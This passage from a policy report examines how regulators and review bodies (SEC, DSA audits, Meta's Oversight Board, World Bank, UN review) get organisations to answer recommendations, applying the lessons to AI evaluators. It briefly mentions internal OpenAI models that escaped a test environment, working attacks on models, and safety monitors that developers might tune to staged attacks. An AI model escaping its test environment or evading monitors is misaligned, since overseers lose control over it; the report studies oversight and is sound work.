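The PCAOB's design handles the same finding well if the developer fixes the problem, because the finding can then stay private. However, the same text might work on other companies' models, and their developers would get no warning. The design fails badly if the developer does nothing. Publishing a working attack would endanger the public more than the developer, so the developer has little reason to believe the evaluator's threat to do it. Publication is therefore a weak penalty for the most dangerous findings,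 unless the evaluator can reveal that a serious problem remains without giving details that would help an attacker.

### The power behind the letters

SEC staff rarely need to resort to enforcement, but companies know it is possible. Hutton and colleagues quote Robert Bayless, a former chief accountant of the division that writes the letters, who said that the overwhelming majority of companies quietly correct their accounts when challenged. Only the most egregious errors lead to enforcement. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Both figures continued to decline.

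SEC staff can also delay a sale of shares, because a company raising money from the public has to resolve their comments before the SEC clears the sale. The closest equivalent for AI would be an evaluator whose questions a developer had to resolve before releasing a model.

The PCAOB can fine audit firms as well as damage their reputations. It completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its penalties for poor auditing halved to $17.6 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC and PCAOB enforcement falls sharply*. In November 2026 it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

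Most AI evaluators have none of these powers. METR, for example, can publish its findings but cannot fine anyone or delay a release. The SEC studies find that publication helped, but they compare private and public letters from the same powerful regulator, so they cannot show how much publication achieves on its own. It might achieve less, because a developer can ignore the criticism without risking a penalty, or it might matter more, because an evaluator without powers has few other ways to get a developer's attention.

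Now that Anthropic is listed, SEC staff can question how it describes the risks from its models. They would check whether it had described those risks fully and clearly to investors, without judging whether the models were safe. If they sent comments on its November share offering, the letters and replies could become public from mid-December, or several months later if the backlog persists.

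## How online platforms answer auditors and Meta's Oversight Board

Two schemes already make large technology companies answer outside recommendations in public. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the biggest online platforms to carry out their auditors' recommendations or justify refusing. Meta has promised to answer recommendations from the Oversight Board, which it created to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Google and Meta, which develop advanced AI, already write such answers. OpenAI will soon have to do so too, because the Act now covers part of ChatGPT.

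### One month to comply or explain

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, as Google (2025) notes in its answer to its auditor. Zornetta (2026) writes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that critics had often questioned whether the data that platforms publish about themselves were reliable and complete, and had called for someone to verify them.

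The auditor judges the platform's compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the platform has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" explaining how it will carry them out. If it refuses a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe "any alternative measures" it has taken to fix the problem, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. That wording seems to let a platform refuse without taking alternative measures, as long as it gives reasons.

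Article 42 requires the platform to send the audit and its answer to the European Commission without undue delay, and to publish both within three months of receiving the audit. The platform can remove confidential material from the public version if it gives the Commission the full text and its reasons for the cuts. The first reports were due by 28 November 2024, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. In the second round, X received its audit on 1 September 2025 and dated its answer the same month (X, 2025). Both became public in late November.

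### What the auditors found

KPMG, one of the firms that carry out these audits, has compared the first two rounds. The table combines its figures with Compact's.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Better overall opinion | Wikipedia | Stripchat (positive), Snapchat (positive with comments) |
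| Obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |

According to KPMG, Facebook and Instagram make up the rest of the second round. Their auditor probably withheld an overall opinion. Temu and XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025, possibly because the Commission did not bring them under the strictest rules until mid-2024.

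The overall opinions are not very informative, because a platform that fails one obligation gets the same result as one that fails twenty. The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, and KPMG (2026) presents them as steady improvement. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* also notes that the share of negative conclusions almost halved. Some platforms probably fixed what their auditors criticized, since most kept the same auditor, who could check the following year.

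Passing an audit could be fairly easy. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all nineteen first-round audit reports on the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. The auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork linked each risk to a countermeasure. Few judged whether the countermeasures were good enough.

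Their recommendations were similarly modest. The Act requires a platform to assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended clearer internal policies on when to make these assessments. They did not name a feature that the platform should have assessed but hadn't. Naming one would have required them to decide how much risk counts as critical. A platform can carry out such a recommendation by writing a policy and training some staff, so a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence of how well it handles risk.

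The auditors had some excuse because the duty was new and had no settled benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some reports at least disclosed the benchmarks platforms had defined for themselves. This disclosure helps readers understand what a positive conclusion means, but it also shows that platforms partly chose the standard their auditors applied. AI evaluators could easily end up applying standards partly chosen by the developers they evaluate, since developers write their own safety frameworks.

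When the European Commission issued detailed rules for the audits, it said it hoped the published reports would let the public compare platforms. Comparison has proved difficult. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how auditors of eight platforms checked one fairly simple duty, letting users label their posts as commercial, and found that the reports documented compliance in very different ways.

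### X refuses its auditor's recommendations

According to Albert, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on how a platform managed systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data-related risks but failed to produce it.

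FTI also criticized how X assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up might increase risk.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It said the Commission was already investigating it, the scope of the obligations was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. The last reason has some force, because a platform could spend a lot on a fix that the regulator later considers wrong. But it doesn't apply to every finding. The Commission's decision seems unlikely to affect whether X should show its auditor an assessment that X said it had.

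X then replaced FTI with BDO. The Act allows this, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold a conclusion on an obligation in many cases where the Commission is investigating it. BDO followed that advice, so X's second audit has no conclusions on the obligations the Commission suspected X of breaching. Of the nineteen platforms in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

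The coalition's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for the same reason. Audits of the platforms the regulator most suspects are therefore the least informative to the public.

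This practice can also make compliance look better than it is. KPMG's percentages for the three kinds of conclusion add up to 100 in both years, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If one auditor finds a failure and the next declines to judge, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has fixed nothing. X is only one platform, so this probably explains a small part of the improvement.

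BDO did not judge X's answers to its recommendations either, writing in its audit report that it expressed no opinion on the separate implementation report (X, 2025). The Act does not require anyone to publish a grade for these answers, so there is no official verdict on X's refusal of FTI's recommendations.

### Whether the Commission uses the audits

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $1.2 billion, twice the maximum for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But a platform complies with Article 37 if it gives reasons for refusing an auditor's recommendation. To fine the platform for the underlying problem, the Commission must itself establish that the problem breaches the Act.

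On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, its first fine under the Act. Albert explains that the decision is based on the Commission's own legal findings, although audits can add to the facts it considers. FTI's *Independent Audit* (2024) of X cannot have prompted the case, because the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and the audit came in August 2024. When the Commission issued the fine, it was still investigating X's management of systemic risks, which FTI had criticized most severely.

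The prospect of a fine can produce a more concrete change than an audit recommendation. In November 2026, Meta settled a case under the Act and avoided a fine by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). Anyone in the EU can check that change by trying to report a post, whereas few outsiders could check whether a platform had clarified an internal policy.

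The audits may still have helped out of public view. The Commission sees the full reports, and its staff could use a critical audit to decide which documents to request. If they do, a platform has more to fear from its auditor than the published decisions suggest. The Commission could easily show platforms whether this is so by stating in its decisions whether an audit contributed.

### ChatGPT comes under the Act

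The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, which include the audits. These rules will give it a legal duty to answer outside recommendations, which none of the main AI laws imposes.

The first platforms covered had about a year between the start of their duties and their first audit. On the same timetable, OpenAI would receive its first audit around January 2028, adopt its answer about a month later and publish both by about April.

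The duty will also cover only part of what OpenAI does. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that it applies to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The risks OpenAI must assess include illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security. An auditor could therefore recommend changes to how ChatGPT answers searches about suicide. The Act almost certainly does not cover METR's and Redwood Research's findings about the internal OpenAI models that escaped a test environment, because those models were not part of a public search engine.

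The search engine's boundary is less clear, since OpenAI has built search into the rest of ChatGPT. If someone asks for medical advice and the model looks up two web pages before replying, an auditor could reasonably treat the whole reply as a search result. OpenAI may prefer a narrower reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to answer many such questions through its supervision over the coming months.

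### Meta's promise to answer within 60 days

The Oversight Board started work in 2020 with academics, journalists and civil society figures among its members, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. People who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take their case to the Board. Meta must follow the Board's decision on the post unless doing so could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024).

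The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules. Meta can refuse them, but it must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts 558,235 appeals, 65 decisions and 48 recommendations in 2024. Meta gave the Board binding power only where complying is easy, since restoring one post takes almost no effort, while changing a rule affects billions of users.

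Meta sorts its answers to the Oversight Board's recommendations into five categories: implementing in full, implementing in part, assessing feasibility, work Meta already does, and no further action. In 2024 it switched from publishing progress reports every quarter to every six months. Meta said this was partly because its staff had limited time. The latest full report, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), covers the 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025.

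A committee of Oversight Board members uses public and internal Meta data to judge Meta's progress on the Board's recommendations, according to the Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. In its tracker, the Board rates Meta's answer to each recommendation separately from the action Meta took. In one entry, it rated Meta's answer "comprehensive" even though Meta declined the recommendation after studying whether it was feasible. Under a similar scheme, an AI developer could get credit for a careful refusal, while readers could still see that it had refused.

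### Four different success rates

The Board's annual report gives the status of its recommendations as of 18 August 2025. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, with published evidence | 60 | 19% |
| Partly carried out, with published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports it as done, or as work it already does, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
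| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The Board's headline figure is that Meta has implemented, is implementing or already does 74% of 317 recommendations. The first four rows of the table add up to 77% of 315, so the Board may have compiled the two figures at different times. A larger problem is that published evidence shows full implementation of only 19% of recommendations and at least partial implementation of 34%.

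Meta gives a still higher figure in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, where it says it has committed to implementing or exploring 80% of the 326 recommendations. Exploring a recommendation does not oblige Meta to carry it out. The Board's homepage gives a fourth figure, 60% implemented or in progress, for an older total of more than 250 recommendations.

These distinctions are easy to miss. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported that Meta had implemented about 75% of the Board's recommendations, more than twice the 34% with published evidence. The true rate, which nobody outside Meta can calculate, is probably higher than 34%, because Meta may have finished some work without publishing proof, and some of the 89 recommendations in progress need years of work.

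The 47 recommendations in the fourth row are particularly hard to interpret because they mix cases where Meta says it has made the change with cases where it says it was already doing what the Board wanted. The Board's co-chairs write in the same report that their method requires proof from Meta, yet their headline includes all 47. Some of Meta's claims that it was already doing the work are likely to be true, because the Board cannot know every internal practice. But the Board deserves no credit for that work, just as Victoria's coroners deserve none for the 36% of recommended actions that organisations took for other reasons.

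Meta either omitted the 26 recommendations in the last row from its answer or replaced them with something different from what the Board had asked for. The number of such recommendations rose by 10 in a year, while the number Meta declined outright barely changed. An AI developer could likewise agree to "improve monitoring" when an evaluator had asked it to monitor a specific kind of activity, so a published record needs a separate category for such answers.

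### What Meta means by "complete"

Many of the Board's recommendations include a test for when the Board will consider them implemented, so readers can compare Meta's verdict with that test. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta marks several recommendations "complete" without reporting that it met the test.

| What the Board asked for | The Board's test | What Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
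| Quick access to its new research tool for people who had used the old one | A list of earlier users, with at least 75% admitted within three weeks | A new application portal; no list, for privacy reasons |
| A research tool as good as the old one | A survey in which at least 75% of users can do their research | Improvements and continuing feedback; no survey results |
| Research on whether its penalties deter misinformation | A published summary of the results | Policy updates and internal work; no research results |
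| Data on governments' requests to remove health misinformation | A separate section in its regular report | Other reports and case studies; no separate section |

Meta labels all four "implementing in part", so it doesn't claim to have done everything the Board wanted. "Complete" seems to mean that Meta has finished working on a recommendation. Meta's privacy objection in the first case is a reasonable ground for withholding names, but it could have published how long applicants waited without identifying anyone.

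The Board also asked Meta for figures on how often governments request the removal of posts under Meta's own rules, which can take a post down worldwide. Meta now considers this implemented, citing its reports for the EU and Turkey. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, concluded that Meta had not fully complied with the Board's recommendations on these requests. Meta may have published more since SMEX wrote, but figures for the EU and Turkey leave out most of the world.

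Meta compiled some of those EU figures because the Digital Services Act requires transparency reports. It also used them to close a recommendation the Board made after Facebook suspended Donald Trump, which called for information on account restrictions broken down by region and country. Meta points to data on EU member states. In these cases the law may have influenced Meta's disclosures more than the Board did, and Meta's tally of completed recommendations does not distinguish between their effects.

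### The word "shaheed"

The Board has changed some of Meta's policies, including its rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied the word to people on its list of dangerous individuals, and the word led to more removals than any other. Meta asked the Board for advice and changed its policy after the Board recommended allowing the word unless the post contained signals of violence or praised someone on the list.

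The Oversight Board then tried to measure the effect by comparing widely viewed public posts from March to August 2024 with those from October 2024 to April 2025. It found 19.5% more posts a day containing the word after the change. The increase fits what the Board expected, but other events could also have contributed. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, which would have prompted many posts about martyrs under any policy. A comparison with a platform that had not changed its rules would have strengthened the evidence.

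A company that has asked for advice is also easier to influence. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and stopped scanning proactively for less serious violations. The Board responded that April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Another recommendation from the period asked Meta to assess whether Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, work as well as professional fact-checking when false information threatens public safety. At the end of 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility". That answer met the deadline and counts towards Meta's 80%, although Meta has not agreed to do the assessment.

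### Who pays, who grades and what refusal costs

| | Digital Services Act audits | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the questioner | The platform, which also chooses the auditor | Meta, through a trust |
| Deadline for an answer | One month | 60 days |
| Who grades the answer | Nobody has to | The Board |
| What refusal costs | Possibly a fine, if the Commission finds a breach | Bad publicity |

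Both companies pay for the review, but Meta cannot replace the Board as easily as X replaced FTI. Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. The Board could therefore criticize the January 2025 overhaul without risking the money it already had.

The Board's future funding is less secure. Meta contributed $30 million in 2024 to fund the Board through 2027, and later added a reported $13 million to extend this through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza welcomed the extension and reported that Meta would keep responding publicly to recommendations. But people who spoke to Platformer for *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* said Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028, and had recently referred fewer cases.

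Meta may simply want to save money, since it is spending heavily on AI infrastructure. Either way, the Board depends on the company it criticizes to renew its funding. An AI evaluator that takes no money from developers avoids this problem, though it still needs them to give it access. A trust funded by several developers would give each one less power to shut it down. Platformer reports that the Board's trust might create an entity that does similar work for other platforms.

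The Board grades its own recommendations, so it has a reason to choose a generous headline figure, but it publishes enough detail for readers to calculate a stricter one. Researchers could calculate similar figures for the Digital Services Act by matching each auditor's recommendations with the platform's answer and the next year's audit. The results would show how often platforms refuse recommendations and whether they keep their promises. This work would be most useful if researchers finished it before OpenAI has to write its first answer.

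## How answering becomes box-ticking

An organisation can answer every recommendation on time and change very little. Sociologists call this decoupling, when an organisation adopts a policy that outsiders expect but its daily work goes on much as before. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that this happens when meeting outside expectations would get in the way of the work. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. At an AI developer, a policy team might sincerely promise a better monitor while the engineers who would have to build it are busy with the next release.

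Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that an organisation can also carry out a policy faithfully and still fail to achieve its purpose. For example, a developer might write new guidance on monitoring, as promised, and catch no more misbehaviour than before. A reviewer who checked only whether the developer kept its promise would not notice the problem.

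### Answers that commit to nothing

Boilerplate, familiar from British companies' governance reports, can even hide whether the answer is yes or no. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, has an Independent Evaluation Office that sends recommendations to the fund's managers. The office's *Review of the GEF Management Action Record (MAR)* (2022) found that managers' replies were usually unclear about how far they agreed. Managers wrote that they "appreciated", "welcomed" or "took note of" a recommendation, and the office used text-analysis software to help sort the replies into agreement, partial agreement and rejection.

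A reader can spot boilerplate by checking whether the answer would still make sense under a different finding. One remedy is a form that requires the developer to accept, partly accept or reject the finding, and then respond to the evaluator's evidence. The form would also need an "undecided" option, with a date for the decision, because the developer may have to answer before knowing whether a fix is feasible.

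Fully accepting a recommendation can also be an empty response if there is no deadline and nobody is responsible for acting on it. In 2017 the GEF's evaluators recommended a work plan for knowledge management, which is how the fund collects and shares what it learns. Managers fully agreed but set no deadline. The evaluators again recommended a strategy in 2020, and when they stopped tracking the original recommendation in 2021, there was still no plan.

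Across the GEF's records, managers fully adopted 37 of the 84 recommendations (44%) where their reply named specific actions, and 12 of the 54 (22%) where it did not. Some of the difference is probably because it is easier to name actions for simple requests. But without a date, outsiders also cannot call anything late. The evaluators postponed judging 47 recommendations because it was too early to assess progress, and managers had given no timeline for 36 of them.

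Requiring a date and a named person for every acceptance would help, but managers who expect to be held to a plan may promise less. The Inter-American Development Bank lets managers revise their plans, and it documents each change. The bank's evaluation office still wanted fuller reasons for the changes (OVE, 2020). An AI developer could also be allowed to revise its plans, as long as the original deadline stayed visible beside the new one.

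### The World Bank's action plans

The World Bank found that dates and targets could become a distraction. Its Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the Bank's board, used to rate how far managers had adopted its recommendations. In 2011 the two sides agreed that managers would write action plans with specific targets, to make their commitments clearer, and that the evaluators would rate progress against those plans.

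In *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2017*, the Independent Evaluation Group rated progress as "substantial" or better for over 90% of recommendations in their fourth year, but a plan only had to be more than half complete to count as "substantial". Managers had completed at least 90% of the plan for 52% of recommendations, and all of it for 20%.

The planned actions often fell short of the recommendations. Managers told the evaluators that they typically drew plan items from work already in their programme. The Bank's private-sector arm promised three forestry projects with local participation, and counted towards that total only projects that had already started. Other items produced documents that few people used. Of 47 planned actions on forests and climate adaptation, 10 were tools or guidance and 11 were studies or similar products. Staff delivered most of these, with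 limited effect on the Bank's projects. They also held only one of the five workshops or training events they had promised.

Managers could therefore score well without fixing the original problem, and both they and the evaluators described the annual updates as box-ticking. But Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, thought the 90% figure was good news and complained that the evaluators made more recommendations than the Bank could carry out (Edwards, 2018, *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report*). Caroline Heider, who led the evaluators, replied that the problem was instead the number of actions managers had listed.

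In 2020 the Bank abandoned the action plans. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Management Action Record* explains that annual reviews now compare progress with the outcome each recommendation was meant to produce. The reform also ended the ratings, although the group's *Post Evaluation Actions* describes evaluators once again rating progress towards outcomes. Because the old and new systems measure different things, comparing their results cannot show whether managers now act on more of the advice.

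A year later, the GEF made the opposite change and began tracking managers' action plans instead of recommendations. Its replies became more precise: 63% gave a time frame after the change, compared with 31% before. But the GEF now risks the problem the Bank had just tried to escape.

For AI, an evaluator could check both whether a developer kept its promise and whether the fix worked. If a developer promises to retrain a monitor, the evaluator would confirm that it did so and then test whether the monitor catches the activity it used to miss. This test needs continued access, computing power and staff time, so evaluators could probably run it only for their more serious findings.

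An outsider can detect recycled work by asking when it started. Listing work that began before the finding separately would stop a developer from presenting an old project as a response. But if only new work earned credit, a developer that heard about a likely finding would have a reason to delay the repair until the finding formally arrived. The record should therefore credit early repairs without counting them as effects of the duty to answer.

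### Vague requests at the United Nations

Evaluators can also make answering easier by asking for less, and the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review has produced a large record of what happens when they do. About every five years, other governments recommend changes to each member state's human rights policies. The state decides which to accept and "notes" the rest, which usually amounts to refusing them.

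The researcher Edward McMahon devised a way to classify the recommendations by their verbs. The table combines acceptance rates from Lane (2026), in *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*, with implementation rates from *Beyond promises* (2014), a study by UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the reviews. Both sets of rates cover the first round, which began in 2008. The table leaves out a small group of requests to share information or seek help.

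| What the recommendation asks for | Accepted | At least partly carried out by mid-term | Fully carried out by mid-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue doing something | 95% | 64% | 30% |
| Consider doing something | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| Act, in general terms | 82% | 52% | 16% |
| Take a specific action | 56% | 35% | 13% |

Governments accepted general requests 26 percentage points more often than specific ones, but fully carried them out only 3 points more often. Most of the remaining advantage was in partial implementation, which UPR Info explains is easier to achieve when a request is general. Almost any step satisfies a request to take further steps on access to education, while a request to commute all death sentences leaves much less room for interpretation.

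The implementation figures are rough. UPR Info had information on 11,527 recommendations, a little over half of those it asked about, and much of that information came from campaign groups. It judged that governments had fully carried out 18% of these recommendations after two and a half years. According to Lane, the Universal Rights Group put the figure at 48% after about four years, relying on governments' own reports. Some of the difference is due to the extra time, but governments also have an incentive to describe their progress generously.

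Vague requests are tempting because people judge performance by acceptance rates. Marcial Boo, writing for Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, criticized the government for accepting only 40% of its recommendations when the global average was 85%. Lane calculates an average of 75% for the third round.

Respondents even differ on what counts as accepting a recommendation. France received 355 recommendations in its 2023 review, accepted 274, accepted 34 in part and noted 47. According to the Geneva Centre's *Universal Periodic Review Outcomes* (2023), one reason France gave for not fully accepting a recommendation was that it had already carried it out. Meta, by contrast, counts work it already does towards its success rate. An AI developer following France's practice would look less cooperative than one following Meta's, even if both had done the same things.

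A recommendation is probably too vague if nobody can describe what evidence would show it had been carried out. UPR Info urges governments to make requests specific, measurable and time-bound. But specific requests are refused more often, and they sometimes call for the wrong remedy, since the evaluator may know less about the system than its developer does. An AI evaluator could reduce the risk of choosing the wrong remedy by specifying a result and leaving the method open. For example, it might ask for a monitor that catches 95% of a set of staged attacks, although the developer could then tune the monitor to those attacks and neglect others.

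### Refusing the few that matter

A developer can also get a high acceptance rate from specific recommendations if most of them are cheap to carry out. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 recommendations. Fifteen ask for small changes, such as correcting documentation or keeping logs for longer. The other five are expensive and include rebuilding a safeguard and delaying a release. If the developer accepts the fifteen and refuses the five, its acceptance rate is 75%.

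Now suppose that, before seeing the replies, the evaluator had divided 100 points among the recommendations according to how much risk each would remove. It gave each cheap change 1 point and each expensive one 17. The risk-weighted score is

points for accepted recommendations ÷ points for all recommendations = 15 ÷ 100 = 15%.

| What the developer does | Raw score | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
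| Accepts the 15 cheap recommendations | 75% | 15% |
| Accepts those 15 but carries out only 10 | 50% carried out | 10% carried out |
| Accepts only the 5 expensive recommendations | 25% | 85% |

The points would be guesses, but they do not have to be very accurate to be useful. If each expensive change removed only three times as much risk as a cheap one, the developer's weighted score would be 50%, still well below 75%.

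Weighting can also help a developer that sets sensible priorities. OpenAI acted on half of the 22 gpt-oss recommendations, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. If urgent recommendations count three times as much as the others, OpenAI's score rises from 50% to 63%.

Deciding how many points each change is worth would take time and cause arguments. An evaluator might give fewer points to a change it expected the developer to refuse, so it should set and publish the points before the developer replies. Points can also mislead when two changes address the same weakness, because the second may remove little risk once the developer has made the first. A low score doesn't prove that the developer was reckless, since the evaluator may have overestimated the danger. Readers would still need to see each refusal and the reasons for it.

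Even without a scoring system, an outsider can check whether a developer's refusals are concentrated among the most urgent or costly recommendations. An evaluator could make this easy by putting refused urgent recommendations at the top of its published list. This would take less work than scoring every recommendation, but it wouldn't let readers compare developers.

### Evaluators who ask for less

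Restrictions such as OpenAI's 14-day limit for its gpt-oss reviewers may keep the hardest recommendations off the list. Others can drop out of follow-up after managers refuse them. The World Bank's action record tracked only recommendations that managers had at least partly accepted.

The GEF used to track recommendations even after its managers had rejected them. Five of these had left its records by 2021, and managers had largely or fully adopted three of the five. In one case, evaluators recommended giving some countries more freedom to move money between environmental programmes. Managers refused because this would break an existing funding agreement, then made the change in the next agreement. Under the World Bank's rules, nobody would have recorded that change of mind. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate of later adoption.

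An evaluator could expose a narrow scope by publishing the terms of its work and a list of what it asked to examine but could not. Outsiders could compare that list with the findings. The evaluator may lose access as a result, since a developer could prefer an evaluator that did not publish such a list.

Evaluators may also soften the wording of a recommendation to preserve a relationship. Lane describes a study by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, who found that relations between governments affect whether they make recommendations in the Universal Periodic Review and how strong those recommendations are. Governments often ask a state to "consider" a controversial change instead of asking for the change itself. This seems to gain them little, since states in the third round accepted 51% of requests to consider something and 52% of specific requests. Some of the softer requests may have concerned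 subjects on which the state would have refused anything, so the figures do not prove that softening is useless.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether discussions between evaluators and managers improve recommendations or soften them. Managers at the GEF agreed with 76% of recommendations in the early years of its tracking system and 89% after its 2021 reform. The evaluators give some of the credit to talking with managers about the recommendations. Those talks could have removed factual mistakes or demands that managers disliked. In one trial, the World Bank went further and let managers draft the recommendations themselves. Heider said that involving managers earlier would not undermine her office's independence.

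A rising acceptance rate is a warning sign if the recommendations are also getting milder. Publishing the draft recommendations beside the final ones would let readers judge the changes, much as METR's successive reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report did. But evaluators who knew their drafts would become public might leave out tentative concerns, including some correct ones.

### More answers than anyone can read

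Even candid answers have little effect if nobody reads them. McMahon reports in *Framing the Picture* that governments made almost 80,000 recommendations in the first 33 sessions of the Universal Periodic Review, and slightly over 3,000 in each recent session. The average state received 111 in the first round and 210 in the third. Even specialists have not kept up with this volume. Lane found no cross-country study of what happened to the recommendations from the second or third rounds.

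Boards also have trouble following every item in a plan. Otaviano Canuto, who chaired the World Bank board's committee on the evaluators' work, told Edwards that the board would watch whether managers carried out their plans but could not follow the smaller details. Managers could reasonably conclude that nobody above them would notice a weak item in a long plan.

Large numbers of findings also encourage answers in bulk. In the early years of the Universal Periodic Review, governments usually answered questions in clusters, which left most issues unaddressed. With a language model, a developer could instead produce 200 separate answers in an afternoon, each polite, well organised and tailored to the wording of its finding. AI developers have published too few answers for anyone to know whether they write them this way.

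In the earlier model of the developer's choice, a defensible rejection cost $100,000 to write, and the developer made any repair with a net cost below $600,000. If a language model cuts the writing cost to $1,000, that limit falls to $501,000, a fairly small drop. The drop is much larger if fluent text also makes weak excuses harder to spot. If the chance of punishment falls from 5% back to 2% as a result, the limit falls to $201,000, almost exactly where it was when the developer could stay silent.

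Answers written this way tend to restate the finding at length and add no new facts about the system. Evaluators could therefore require something a writer cannot produce from the finding alone, such as a test result, a sample of logs or a meeting with the engineer responsible. Providing this takes staff time and may expose sensitive details, so the requirement would suit serious findings better than minor ones. Evaluators can also use language models to compare hundreds of answers and flag the evasive ones, but developers can run the same check on their drafts.

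Sending fewer recommendations is a simpler remedy. In 2017, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group was tracking 146 recommendations from 23 evaluations. Its latest review (Independent Evaluation Group, 2025) covered 72 from 28, or fewer than three per evaluation. Different counting methods may explain some of the drop, and the group still suggested clarifying who was responsible for what. A short list is easier to follow, but it depends on evaluators knowing which problems matter. With AI, a weakness that looks minor in one model could become serious in a more capable one, so the findings left off the list should at least stay on file.

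### Promises that become real later

Some commitments made only for show become real over time. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik described a government agency in a post-communist country that at first used a budgeting formula only for show, but later used it in earnest after people who believed in it had gained influence. Something similar could happen at an AI developer that hires staff to answer safety findings. People whose job is to explain why a problem hasn't been fixed may start to press for the fix, provided they have enough standing to be heard.

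Governments sometimes change their minds after refusing a recommendation. Denmark noted 51 recommendations in 2011 and accepted 20 of them three years later. By the middle of the first round, governments had acted on 19% of the recommendations they noted, compared with 55% of those they accepted. They may have acted for reasons unrelated to the review, such as an election or a court ruling.

Repeating a finding may also help. In 2004 the GEF's evaluators recommended that the fund better measure how much its projects cut greenhouse gas emissions. They stopped tracking the recommendation in 2006 with the work unfinished, then raised it again in 2013. This time the fund set up three working groups, and it had new guidelines by June 2015. An evaluator that closes unresolved findings after a year or two would miss late changes like this and lose the chance to prompt them. But if every finding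 stays open, the list grows until nobody reads it. A workable compromise might be to retest the most serious refused findings on each new model and let the minor ones lapse.

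## Secrecy, liability and free-speech law as limits on a public answer

An AI developer may have a good answer to a safety finding but not want to publish it, because it might help an attacker or a competitor, or give someone evidence for a lawsuit. In the United States, a law that forced the developer to publish might also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak.

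### Who controls what METR publishes

METR first worked on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Its terms have generally improved since then, but they still vary.

| METR's work | What the developer could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|
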